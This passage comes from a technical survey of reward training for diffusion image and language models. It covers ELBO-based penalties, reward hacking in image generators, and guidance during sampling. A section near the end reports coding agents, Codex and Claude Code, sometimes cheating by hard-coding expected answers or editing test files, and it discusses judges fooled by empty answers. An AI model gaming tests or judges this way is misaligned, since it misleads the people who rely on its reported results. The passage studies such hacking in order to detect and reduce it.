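| "moon" when "red" is visible | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| "red" when "moon" is visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
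| Probability of "red moon", filling "red" first | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "red moon", filling "moon" first | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| True probability with a random order | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| Probability implied by the ELBO | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The model now produces the bad answer more often, even though the ELBO has fallen and the penalty appears to have worked. The ELBO averages logarithms, so training can lower it without limit by making a single order nearly impossible. If the other order doesn't change, this only halves the true probability.

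Raising the ELBO is safer than lowering it, because raising it raises a lower bound on the true log-probability. Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPG* that the usual training objective is a lower bound on the expected reward only if no reward is negative.

Their method, sandwiched policy gradient (SPG), raises the ELBO for answers with positive advantages and lowers an upper bound for the others. Apart from a constant, the upper bound is

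(1/β) · Σᵢ log E[ w · p(xᵢ | unmasked tokens, c)^β ]

The expectation is over random maskings that hide token i, w is a weight that depends on the noise level, and β is at least 1. The formula averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so a high probability under one masking keeps the bound high even if the probability under another drops to zero. In the example, with β = 1, this expression rises from log 0.2025 to log 0.225, so training to lower it would work against the change shown in the table.

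The guarantee is still weaker than the name suggests. The constant grows with the number of denoising steps, so the upper bound can lie far above the true probability. Lowering the bound then need not lower the probability. The bound is also hard to estimate from a few maskings. In practice, Wang and colleagues penalize bad answers with an equal mixture of the two bounds.

The options were compared on LLaDA-8B, an open masked diffusion model. The tests included Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. The scores are averages over three answer lengths.

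| Penalty for bad answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Lower bound (ELBO) | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from penalizing bad answers at all. On Countdown, ELBO-based penalties add 21.6 points, and switching to the mixture adds another 2.8. The failure in the example is therefore possible, but it can't be typical on these tasks.

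The choice of which tokens to mask made as much difference. LLaDA generates an answer in blocks, so during generation the text before the current block is finished and everything after it is masked. When Wang and colleagues used this masking pattern in their estimates, Countdown accuracy with the upper bound rose from 45.4 to 69.3 percent.

### One ratio for the whole answer

GRPO also needs the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an answer. Some early methods for diffusion models split the ELBO into one term per token and treated each term as a token's log-probability. Ou and colleagues object that these terms have no such meaning, since only their sum bounds anything. Their method, ESPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

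ρ = exp( (ELBO_new − ELBO_old) / n )

Dividing by the length n keeps the ratio in a usable range, as Wan and colleagues' geometric mean does for a single denoising step. The usual estimate of the KL penalty contains a similar exponential, so ESPO replaces that estimate with half the squared difference between the two models' ELBOs.

In a test on Sudoku, training with per-token ELBO terms made progress at first and then collapsed. The model barely learned when the estimates came from predicting each answer token without seeing any of the others, whether they were used per token or per answer. Learning was stable only with the ELBO of the whole answer. ESPO raised LLaDA-8B's average Sudoku accuracy from 15.7 to 86.0 percent, but it raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, only from 37.0 to 39.5 percent.

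LLaDA 2.1 applies a related method, ELBO-based block-level policy optimization (EBPO), to a model with 100 billion parameters. Bie and colleagues put a noisy copy and a clean copy of the answer into the same input. An attention mask lets the network predict each block from the clean blocks before it, so one pass per noise level covers all the blocks. The sum over blocks and noise levels gives the log-ratio for GRPO's clipped objective. Their benchmarks compare finished models, so the results don't show how much the reward training contributed.

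### Why training collapses

Tang and colleagues attribute the instability of these methods to two mismatches. The ELBO differs from the true log-probability, and it assumes a random filling order, while real samplers work block by block and usually start with the positions predicted with the most confidence.

In the example, a sampler that always filled the first word first would produce "red moon" 40 percent of the time after the update, twice as often as before. One that always filled the second word first would produce it 5 percent of the time, less than the 14 percent implied by the ELBO. Because the order can matter this much, the ELBO need not be a lower bound for the sampler that people actually use.

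Their remedy, guided denoiser self-distillation (GDSD), does without the probability of the finished answer. For each masked copy of an answer, it compares the new and old networks' log-probabilities for the hidden tokens and minimizes

(log p_new − log p_old − ψA)²

where A is the advantage and ψ sets the strength of the update. A second term keeps the network close to a reference model. With ψ = 0.5 and A = −1, the target is 39 percent below the old probability in every masked copy. Making one filling order impossible would therefore not satisfy this loss. In the example, raising "moon" from 0.5 to 0.8 when "red" is visible would count as an error. This advantage follows from the formula, and the experiments don't test it separately.

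The table gives average accuracy for LLaDA-8B, using GDSD's simpler version.

| | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval-Plus | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.7 | 18.7 | 75.9 | 37.0 | 31.7 | 38.8 |
| SPG | 82.4 | 69.9 | 84.2 | 38.4 | 35.0 | 40.5 |
| ESPO | 86.0 | 81.0 | 82.4 | 39.5 | 34.6 | 42.7 |
| GDSD | 89.4 | 83.1 | 85.4 | 40.6 | 38.6 | 42.0 |

Tang and colleagues took some of these scores from the original papers and reran others, so differences of one or two points mean little. ESPO penalizes bad answers with the lower bound alone and still beats SPG on four of the six tests. On Dream-7B, another masked model, a version of GDSD that also centres the network's outputs reached 91.4 percent on Sudoku, compared with 71.8 for ESPO. GDSD's rewards also rose more steadily during training. The results support dropping the probability ratio, but they don't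 show which mismatch caused the problem.

Random error in the estimates is another likely cause. *DARE* (2026) compared several algorithms and found ELBO-based training more fragile, especially with few maskings per answer. One such method, BGPO, collapsed late in training on mathematics. In the example, a single masking after the update gives an estimate anywhere from −0.45 to −3.00, though the ELBO is −1.96. *Read the Trace, Steer the Path* (2026) describes how VRPO, a preference-training method, reduces this error by using the same maskings for the trained model and the reference model. Sharing the maskings removes none of the bias. *DARE* recommends improving the ELBO estimates rather than abandoning ELBO-based training.

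DiffusionGemma also has a numerical problem. In *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Clark (2026) found that log-probabilities drifted by about 0.1 when they replayed its denoising in 16-bit arithmetic. That is an error of roughly 10 percent in a probability ratio that GRPO often clips to within 20 percent of 1. They dropped the ratios and weighted the log-probabilities of the generated tokens by the advantage. *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths* (2026) also avoids both ratios and sequence probabilities. Its method learns a score for each intermediate draft and requires changes in that score to match changes in the probabilities of newly revealed tokens.

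### Do penalties reach the behaviour they target?

Penalties clearly improve accuracy on puzzles, mathematics and code, but a wrong answer that has lost most of its generation paths barely lowers average accuracy. Safety training often aims to make a particular output very rare, and one surviving path could be enough to produce it. A different sampler might also favour that path. This concern is an inference from how the ELBO works, and the puzzle results can't settle it. There is some evidence against the worry about samplers, since SPG-trained models kept their lead when Wang and colleagues changed the block size and the filling order. Developers can check a penalty without relying on the ELBO by generating many answers and counting the bad ones.

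With an autoregressive model, a small enough step down the exact gradient lowers the probability of the punished answer, but it may not lower the probability of a paraphrase. The same is true of paraphrases in diffusion models. The only uncertainty that denoising adds is whether the step lowers the probability of the punished answer itself.

Training with rewards can also worsen behaviour that the rewards don't score. Lu and colleagues trained DiffusionGemma on mathematics, text-processing tasks and calls to software tools, using rewards that checked final answers but not the reasoning before them. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the trained model scored 13.21 points higher than the original when it answered directly, but 0.71 points lower when it reasoned first. Adding a KL penalty towards an earlier checkpoint removed the drop, but that run also left out a small amount of teaching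 from other models, so the penalty may not be the only reason. The reward seems to have caused the drop, and an autoregressive model trained the same way could show the same pattern.

### Learning from the finished image

In image training, the ELBO has looked like an improvement. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, separately varied the loss, the likelihood estimate and the sampler when training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The likelihood estimate mattered most. Their preferred estimate takes only the finished image x, mixes it with fresh noise ε, and measures how well the network predicts the direction between them:

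log p(x) ≈ −E[ w · ‖v(zₜ) − (ε − x)‖² ] + constant

Flow-GRPO adds up the log-probabilities of the recorded denoising steps, so it has to store the partly denoised images and use a sampler that adds noise. The ELBO works with any sampler, including fast deterministic ones. Training with the ELBO raised GenEval accuracy from 24 to 95 percent in 90 GPU-hours and was 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. The starting score is lower than the 63 percent reported for Flow-GRPO because Choi and colleagues generated images without guidance, a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence.

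The result doesn't contradict the criticism of the ELBO in text, because the comparison here is with noisy recorded paths and not with methods that need no likelihood. Some of the same researchers later tried such a method. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, describe ELBO-based ratios as biased and noisy, and replace them with

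r · ‖v − (ε − x)‖² + β · ‖v − v_anchor‖²

where v_anchor is typically the original model's prediction. This matched or outperformed the path-based methods they tested on images and video. Taken together, the two papers suggest that the main benefit comes from learning from the finished image, and less from estimating its probability accurately.

A negative reward in this formula pushes the prediction away from a bad image without specifying a good one. For a single sample with r = −0.5 and β = 1, the best prediction lies on the opposite side of the anchor from the punished direction, at the same distance. If β is smaller than the size of the penalty, there is no best prediction and the push continues without limit. A penalty's effect therefore depends heavily on the anchor and on the rewarded images.

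### DiffusionGemma's joint training for reward and speed

Google DeepMind trained DiffusionGemma for higher rewards and fewer denoising steps at the same time. The model learns from its own answers, which it generates with many steps and little sharpening of its probabilities. A single update then favours high-reward answers and trains the model to reach them in fewer steps. The tasks cover helpfulness, mathematics, coding and following instructions. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives no formula for the combined objective, so it isn't clear how the training penalizes bad answers or whether it uses an ELBO.

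The average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench rose by 10 points, and the number of tokens per network pass rose from 5 to nearly 20. Answer length fell by almost half, whereas autoregressive models often learn to write longer reasoning when trained with rewards. Every update trained the model for both reward and speed, so the results can't separate the effects of the two.

Training also lowered the entropy of the model's predictions. The stopping rule depends on entropy, so even the slow teacher began to finish sooner, and later training used shorter and shorter denoising runs. Training kept making the model faster even after the reward levelled off.

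Lower entropy probably makes late revisions rarer. The sampler redraws every token at each step, but a confident prediction nearly always yields the same token again. At the stopping threshold of 0.005, if a position has one plausible alternative, that alternative has a probability of about 0.0006. If all 256 positions were like this, a redraw would change an average of one token in every six or seven canvases. Lower entropy also makes the sampler stop earlier, which leaves fewer steps for revisions. In an autoregressive model, lower entropy reduces variety but cannot affect revision, because the model never changes a token it has already produced.

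The inferred alignment risk is that the model has fewer chances to correct a confident mistake made early in denoising. The released model can still make large revisions. When asked whether a frog could cross a pond if one unavoidable lily pad sends it back, it initially favoured "Yes" but changed to "No" within six steps. Indirect evidence also suggests that late steps matter less after the joint training. Scores kept improving up to 192 denoising steps before that training, but improved little beyond 48 afterwards.

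## Reward hacking in image and text generators

The reward in training usually stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether people like an image. Reward hacking means scoring higher on the stand-in while doing worse at the real aim. He and colleagues use a formal definition. Let r be the training reward, R the true one, and J_r(p) and J_R(p) their averages over the outputs of a model p. The reward r is hackable relative to a starting model p_ref if

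J_R(p) < J_R(p_ref) for some p that maximizes J_r

A model could then earn the highest possible training reward and still be worse than it was before training. Nobody can compute J_R, so researchers substitute human judgements or reward models not used in training, both of which have errors of their own.

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO's reward for legible text, which uses optical character recognition (OCR) to check whether the right words appear in the image. Without a KL penalty, text accuracy rose from 58 to 93 percent in 600 training steps, but the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds and visible artifacts. The average score from HPSv3, a separate model of human preferences, fell from 9.70 to 8.11. Training on GenEval's object checks instead lowered the HPSv3 score even more, to 6.73.

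### What it looks like in images

Black and colleagues observed reward hacking in 2023, in the first experiments with DDPO. When they rewarded images for being hard to compress, the model eventually produced noise. They also trained it on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, and based the reward on a second model's description of the image. The image generator learned to write the number into the picture, and the second model treated the writing as evidence of the count. One image has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. Black and colleagues had no general remedy, so they chose by eye the last checkpoint before the images deteriorated.

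*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol et al., 2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for aesthetic quality, using the names of 45 animals as prompts. The images improved at first, then became nearly identical. The paper's models trained on human preferences sometimes drew detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

Newer systems fail in similar ways. According to *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), preference models lead to recurring styles, colours and layouts. Rewards with a definite right answer, such as object checks, usually do worse damage, including missing or simplified backgrounds. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) examined 205 failures of a trained model and found two recurring kinds. The model added unrequested, garbled writing,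 for example on a napkin, and it used cinematic photorealism when the prompt named another style.

### Why the images become alike

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that the loss of variety follows from maximizing the average reward, whatever the reward is, whereas Clark and colleagues took it as a sign of deficient rewards. The average is highest only when every image the model generates has the top score. If one image scores 8.01 and a thousand others score 8.00, the model maximizes its average by generating the first one every time. A more accurate reward doesn't help unless it gives all the good images exactly the same score.

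This also explains why one of Clark and colleagues' remedies failed. They randomly switched off up to 95 percent of the units in the reward model, but the images still converged, because the random switching only defines a new average reward with its own maximum. They also tried rewarding differences between the images in a batch, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score. A KL penalty changes the optimum because it keeps some of the original model's spread.

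The formal definition above doesn't account for loss of variety. J_R averages the scores of single images, so a model that produces one excellent image a thousand times gets the same J_R as a model that produces a thousand different images of equal quality. Many papers therefore report diversity separately. This argument doesn't depend on denoising, so autoregressive models should lose variety too.

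### The same failures without denoising

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) studies Janus-Pro, which generates an image autoregressively, as a sequence of discrete tokens. *STAGE* (2025), a paper on reward training for autoregressive image models, also uses Janus-Pro. *AR-GRPO* (2025) applies the token-by-token decision process to such models, with a reward for the complete image.

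Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, in sizes of 1 and 7 billion parameters, with four different rewards:

- HPS, an earlier model of human preferences than HPSv3
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the things named in the prompt
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether image and prompt match
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Training lasted about 3,000 steps. Training on a single reward improved the measures closest to that reward and worsened others. HPS produced oversaturated colours and less accurate objects, and the smaller model's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. The detector and ORM rewards produced simple scenes with the object in the middle. Under all four rewards, the images contained structural errors such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

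To find out why the rewards had not prevented these errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair had one image with artifacts and one without, both for the same prompt. The researchers then checked which image each reward model scored higher, counting a tie as half correct.

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
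| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS does little better than chance, and Aesthetic Score is wrong more often than right. Grounding DINO and ORM usually give both images the same score, presumably because a bent racket still counts as a racket, but when their scores differ, they are correct about three-quarters of the time.

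Hong and colleagues add their own reward, ArtifactReward, which is the probability that an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They improved the question's wording with an automatic search that used about 200 labelled images. If those images overlap with the test pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 is too high. The training results are better evidence. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS when training the smaller model raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58, as rated by GPT-4o on the WISE benchmark. Aesthetic quality fell from 0.61 to 0.55, partly because the colours became less exaggerated.

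The same benchmark complicates the claim that every reward led to hacking. The smaller model's overall score rose with all four original rewards, from 0.28 to between 0.33 and 0.38. The larger model's score fell only with HPS, from 0.469 to 0.451. By this measure, only one of the eight runs left the model worse than before training, which the formal definition of hacking requires. GPT-4o may overlook artifacts too, however. Hong and colleagues also found that none of the original rewards noticeably raised ArtifactReward's score during training. Training therefore didn't remove the artifacts, but some of them may have been there from the start.

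Even so, the experiment shows that a model can develop reward-specific distortions without denoising. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the weakness to the rewards and describes visual reward models as more susceptible to hacking.

### Reward gradients

Diffusion could still make hacking easier. DDPO and GRPO learn from a single number per image. If the reward model is differentiable, a developer can also compute how its score would change with each of the 786,432 colour values in a 512 × 512 image. Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, passes this gradient back through the denoising steps and into the network's weights. It reached high aesthetic scores more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. Passing the gradient back through only the last step worked better than using all 50, because the gradients grew too large over long chains.

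Reward feedback learning (ReFL) is a slightly older method of the same kind. *ImageReward* (2023) introduced it along with a reward model, also called ImageReward, trained on 137,000 expert comparisons. ReFL stops denoising at a random late step, scores the clean image predicted from that step, and sends the gradient back through that one prediction. Its objective also includes the ordinary denoising loss, which helps keep the model close to its original behaviour (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, 2024).

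Gradient-based training favors any change that raises the score, including changes people would consider irrelevant. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this by rewarding a model for pictures of mice and other animals that a classifier labelled as cats. The trained model added cat-like textures and left the animals' shapes mostly unchanged. They also found that training on HPSv2, a preference model, raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.347, while training on PickScore, another preference model, raised it only to 0.288. Most of the gain was therefore specific to one reward model, though some of the difference may reflect differences in taste between the people whose ratings trained the two models.

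*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) found that reward models are least reliable where small changes have a large effect on their loss. To address this, it takes gradients from a smoothed version of the reward model, which responds less to small changes in the image or in the reward model's weights.

Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that methods with access to reward gradients are more prone to hacking, but the evidence for it is weak. DRaFT increases the reward faster than DDPO, so after equal training it is closer to the maximum, and a fair comparison would have to be made at equal reward. DDPO also found the trick with the written numbers without any gradient from the reward. Both kinds of training have the same optimum, so a reward that is hackable for one is hackable for the other.

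The reward gradient can reach the generator's weights because image values are continuous. In Janus-Pro, the random choice of a discrete token blocks it. A generator that produced a continuous image in one step would be just as vulnerable to reward hacking through this gradient, so the vulnerability comes from the type of output rather than from denoising. Reward hacking can also happen without training. In *MIRA* (2025), a method called DNO adjusts the noise behind a single image to raise a reward. With a prompt for a black animal and a reward for brightness, 50 rounds of adjustment produced an unrealistic, almost entirely white picture.

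### Repeated rewards and noisy updates

In their paper on SGPO, Yan and colleagues argue that reward hacking in diffusion models stems from giving every denoising step the same final reward. They say this trains the model to optimize the score in early steps, which barely affect it, and to exaggerate details in late steps.

However, *Think-Then-Generate* (2026) notes that GRPO for language models also repeats the reward. Because the gradient is still correct on average, the repetition can make training noisier but can't create a new optimum for the model to exploit. SGPO's better results don't settle the question, since its late-stage reward acts much like a KL penalty. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, DenseReward, which also treats steps differently, ended with less diversity than DDPO (0.548 against 0.601).

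Noise in the training updates is a more plausible cause of unwanted changes in the images. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compared its own training method with Flow-GRPO at roughly equal rewards. Flow-GRPO's images drifted further in style, and grid-like patterns appeared and disappeared during training. The paper attributes this to noisy updates, which change the model at random in many ways before it reaches a given reward. The reward probably penalizes the grid patterns only slightly, so training removes them slowly. Autoregressive training also has noisy updates, and how the two compare is unknown.

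### Comparing the two kinds of generator

No published study appears to have trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive image model of similar quality with the same reward and the same amount of training. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) states that diffusion models often suffer "severe diversity collapse" under reward training, but it bases this on earlier diffusion papers. *STAGE* reports similar problems in the autoregressive model Janus-Pro, whose images became less varied and often worse after training with GRPO. It also describes instability and reward hacking as persistent challenges for autoregressive models.

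The closest thing to a comparison is *MAR-GRPO* (2026), which trains a hybrid. An autoregressive network determines the content in sequence, and a diffusion module called the head turns its output into image values. When the whole system was trained with HPS as the reward, the score levelled off early and image quality fell later in training. Freezing the head helped with both problems. This could mean the diffusion part is more vulnerable to reward hacking, but freezing it also leaves the model with fewer ways to change its images. The paper emphasizes that training the head sends noisier gradients to the autoregressive part.

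### KL penalties and GARDO

The most common defence is a KL penalty. He et al. compared it with their own method, GARDO. In the table, diversity measures how much images for the same prompt differ.

| | Text reward: accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity | Object reward: accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
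| GRPO, KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The penalty preserved quality and variety, but accuracy was 7 to 14 points lower after the same number of steps. It can also keep a model from learning to do things the original couldn't. He and colleagues trained models to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for a model trained without a penalty and 9 percent for one trained with a strong penalty.

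It is less clear that the penalty prevents hacking. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* found that runs with and without it showed similar hacking at similar rewards, so the penalty mainly slowed training. That could also explain why the penalized models in the table have lower rewards. Black and colleagues had earlier cited evidence from language models that a KL penalty may be no better than stopping training early. Clark and colleagues tested both methods by training on HPSv2 and scoring the results with PickScore. Training fully and then scaling down the change in the weights, which moves the model partway back to the original, worked better than either.

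GARDO applies the KL penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. For each image x it computes

U(x) = w(x) − average of w₁(x) and w₂(x)

where w is the share of the batch that x beats under the training reward, and w₁ and w₂ are the same shares under Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. An image that beats 95 percent of the batch on legible text, but only 20 and 30 percent on the other two, has U = 0.70. Penalizing the roughly 10 percent of images with the highest values was enough to prevent most of the damage.

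The method also resets the reference model to the current one from time to time, so that the penalty doesn't hold back later progress. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which favours good images that are unlike the others. With these changes, 38 percent of the images with ten objects were correct.

GARDO nearly matches the accuracy of training without a penalty, but it only partly protects image quality. With the object reward, its HPSv3 score is still below the original model's. He and colleagues also report Aesthetic Score and ImageReward as evidence of quality, but GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalize. HPSv3 and PickScore are therefore fairer tests. The method can only catch errors that the auxiliary models detect, and in Hong and colleagues' test, Aesthetic Score more often gave the higher score to the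 image with artifacts. Running extra reward models adds computation, and He and colleagues leave open whether the method scales to video.

### Combining and comparing rewards

A developer can also train on several rewards at once, so that exploiting one lowers the score on another. This helps only if the rewards miss different flaws. Combining HPS with an object detector gave Hong and colleagues more balanced results, but the structural errors remained. The existing method T2I-R1 combines four rewards, and adding ArtifactReward still raised the smaller model's realism from 0.49 to 0.56. Mixing rewards also slows progress on the main one. When He and colleagues gave the text reward a weight of 0.8 and two aesthetic rewards 0.1 each, the model learned text rendering much more slowly than with GARDO.

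*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* added detectors for the two failures it had found, unrequested writing and drift towards photographs. The new model performed about as well overall as the previous one. Such detectors cover only known failures, and they need to take the prompt into account, because a photographic style is a fault only if the prompt asks for something else. The paper found that applying its constraints to every prompt could over-correct.

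GRPO can also amplify errors in the reward model, because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards of 0.801, 0.800 and 0.799 therefore give the same advantages as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 (about 1.22, 0 and −1.22), even if the small differences are just errors. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) instead has a preference model compare the images in pairs and uses each image's share of wins as its reward. This helps if the model judges pairs more reliably than it scores single images. He et al. object that this method works only for preference rewards and takes a lot of computation (a group of 24 images has 276 pairs). Their simpler fix is to leave out the division. With the text reward, this raised the HPSv3 score only from 8.11 to 8.32.

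### Training on real images and videos

Real data can replace the reward model. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RealDPO*, train a video model on pairs, each with a real clip and a generated one for the same description. Let e be the model's denoising error on a clip, and e_ref the original model's error. The loss is, up to a weighting,

−log σ( −β · [ (e − e_ref) on the real clip − (e − e_ref) on the generated clip ] )

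where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model gets better at denoising real footage relative to its own earlier output. In a user study based on rankings, the method scored 73.3 for overall quality, compared with 65.6 for the original model and 61.0 for VideoAlign, which relies on a reward model. Ordinary fine-tuning on real clips scored only 58.2, so the contrast with generated clips seems to matter.

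Cheng and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that without a reward model there is nothing to hack. The loss still implicitly rewards whatever separates real clips from generated ones, which could include unwanted traits such as camera shake. The approach also requires carefully filtered footage, which people checked by hand, and real footage is little help in depicting things that don't exist.

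*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) continues to train the reward model alongside the generator, using reference images as examples of what to reward. A trick that earns high reward early in training may therefore stop working later. Judges preferred the method's images to Flow-GRPO's 70 percent of the time for quality when both used PickScore, and 85.3 percent of the time for aesthetics when both used the OCR reward. Some bias remained, since training with PickScore still tended to reduce image quality.

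### Diffusion language models

Nearly all the evidence of reward hacking in text generators comes from non-diffusion models. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems that they could cheat on by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both sometimes cheated. A language model judge was good at spotting clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

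Judges can also be fooled. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests language-model judges on strings that contain no answer, such as "C'est correct". To predict whether a model will learn to exploit a loophole during training, it considers how often the model being trained already produces such a string and how often the judge accepts it. For one judge, it estimates fewer than 0.17 rewarded strings per training step, which the researchers considered too few to justify a training run.

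No published study appears to have measured reward hacking of this kind in a diffusion language model. Most of the reward training described in the previous section used Sudoku, arithmetic and mathematics, where answers can be checked exactly and there is little to exploit. The closest observation is that DiffusionGemma's MMLU-Pro score with reasoning fell slightly after Lu and colleagues' training. Its direct answers improved, so this looks more like an uneven side effect than hacking. DiffusionGemma's original training also rewarded helpfulness, which is much easier to fake than a correct Sudoku solution.

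A test or judge scores only the finished text, so diffusion and autoregressive models can exploit the same loopholes. Denoising could still affect how often a model finds a loophole during training. It could also make a known trick harder to remove, if the penalty lowers the ELBO but leaves one denoising path to the output open. DiffusionGemma would allow a fairly direct comparison, because the same weights can generate text by denoising or token by token. Researchers could train one copy in each mode on programming problems with weak tests, then count how many of each copy's solutions pass those tests but fail hidden ones.

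## Steering the output during sampling

Developers can also steer a finished model without training it further. Guidance changes the network's predictions during sampling so that the output satisfies a condition, such as a topic, an image class or a high reward. It doesn't change the weights or, unlike some other steering methods, edit the network's internal activations.

Diffusion models suit guidance because each denoising step roughly predicts the whole output. If a paragraph should have a hopeful ending, a classifier can judge the predicted ending at an early step, while the sampler can still change the opening to fit that ending. By contrast, FUDGE, a steering method for autoregressive models, has to estimate from the unfinished text whether the finished text will meet the condition.

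In text, this advantage applies only within a single canvas. DiffusionGemma's answers on benchmarks average about 16 canvases, and predicting the end of an answer that long from its first canvas takes as much guesswork as it does with an autoregressive model.

### Guidance from Bayes' rule

Call the condition y, the current draft zₜ and the next draft zₛ. By Bayes' rule,

p(zₛ | zₜ, y) ∝ p(zₛ | zₜ) · p(y | zₛ, zₜ)

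The first factor comes from the ordinary diffusion model and the second from a classifier that can classify noisy drafts. Classifier guidance samples from this product, usually after raising the second factor to a power γ that sets the strength of the guidance.

For images, the sampler needs only a gradient. The gradient of log p(zₜ) with respect to the draft is −ε̂/σₜ, where ε̂ is the noise implied by the network's prediction. Adding γ times the classifier's gradient is the same as replacing ε̂ with

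ε̂ − γσₜ · ∇log p(y | zₜ)

Discrete tokens have no such gradient, so *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's score for the draft with that token in place. Computing this directly takes one classifier run for every possible token at every position, or about 67 million runs per step for a canvas like DiffusionGemma's. A linear approximation cuts this to one forward and one backward pass.

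Classifier-free guidance needs no classifier. Bayes' rule also gives p(y | zₛ, zₜ) ∝ p(zₛ | zₜ, y) / p(zₛ | zₜ), and substituting this into the product leaves, for each position,

guided probability ∝ p(token | zₜ, y)^γ · p(token | zₜ)^(1−γ)

The same network supplies both probabilities, once with the prompt and once without it. Developers usually prepare it for this by dropping the prompt from some training examples. With language models, according to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), the second run can simply put mask tokens where the prompt was. For images, the derivation gives a weighted sum of two predictions:

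x̂(without prompt) + γ · [x̂(with prompt) − x̂(without prompt)]

*Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) describes a competing version of classifier-free guidance for discrete data that combines the two models' transition matrices. This version comes from *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* (2024). An autoregressive model can also use the token formula, but only for the next token.

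### What strong guidance costs

Suppose a position has two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 given the prompt and 0.3 and 0.7 without it. With γ = 2, their weights are 0.6²/0.3 = 1.2 and 0.4²/0.7 = 0.23. The first token's probability rises from 0.6 to 1.2/1.43 = 0.84.

| Strength γ | Probability of the first token | Chance that two draws differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (prompt ignored) | 0.30 | 0.42 |
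| 1 (no extra guidance) | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.01 |

At γ = 1, the model already draws each token as often as it should given the prompt. Higher values exaggerate the prompt's effect on these frequencies and quickly reduce the variety of the output.

Strong guidance can also produce drafts unlike any the network was trained on. If 256 independent positions had these same probabilities, texts that fit the prompt would have the first token at about 154 of them, and almost never at more than 180. Guidance with γ = 2 puts it at about 215, and the network then has to denoise that draft in the next step. Similarly, in images, a guidance strength of 7.5, a common default for Stable Diffusion, would turn a brightness of 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it into 1.25, above the maximum of 1 for white.

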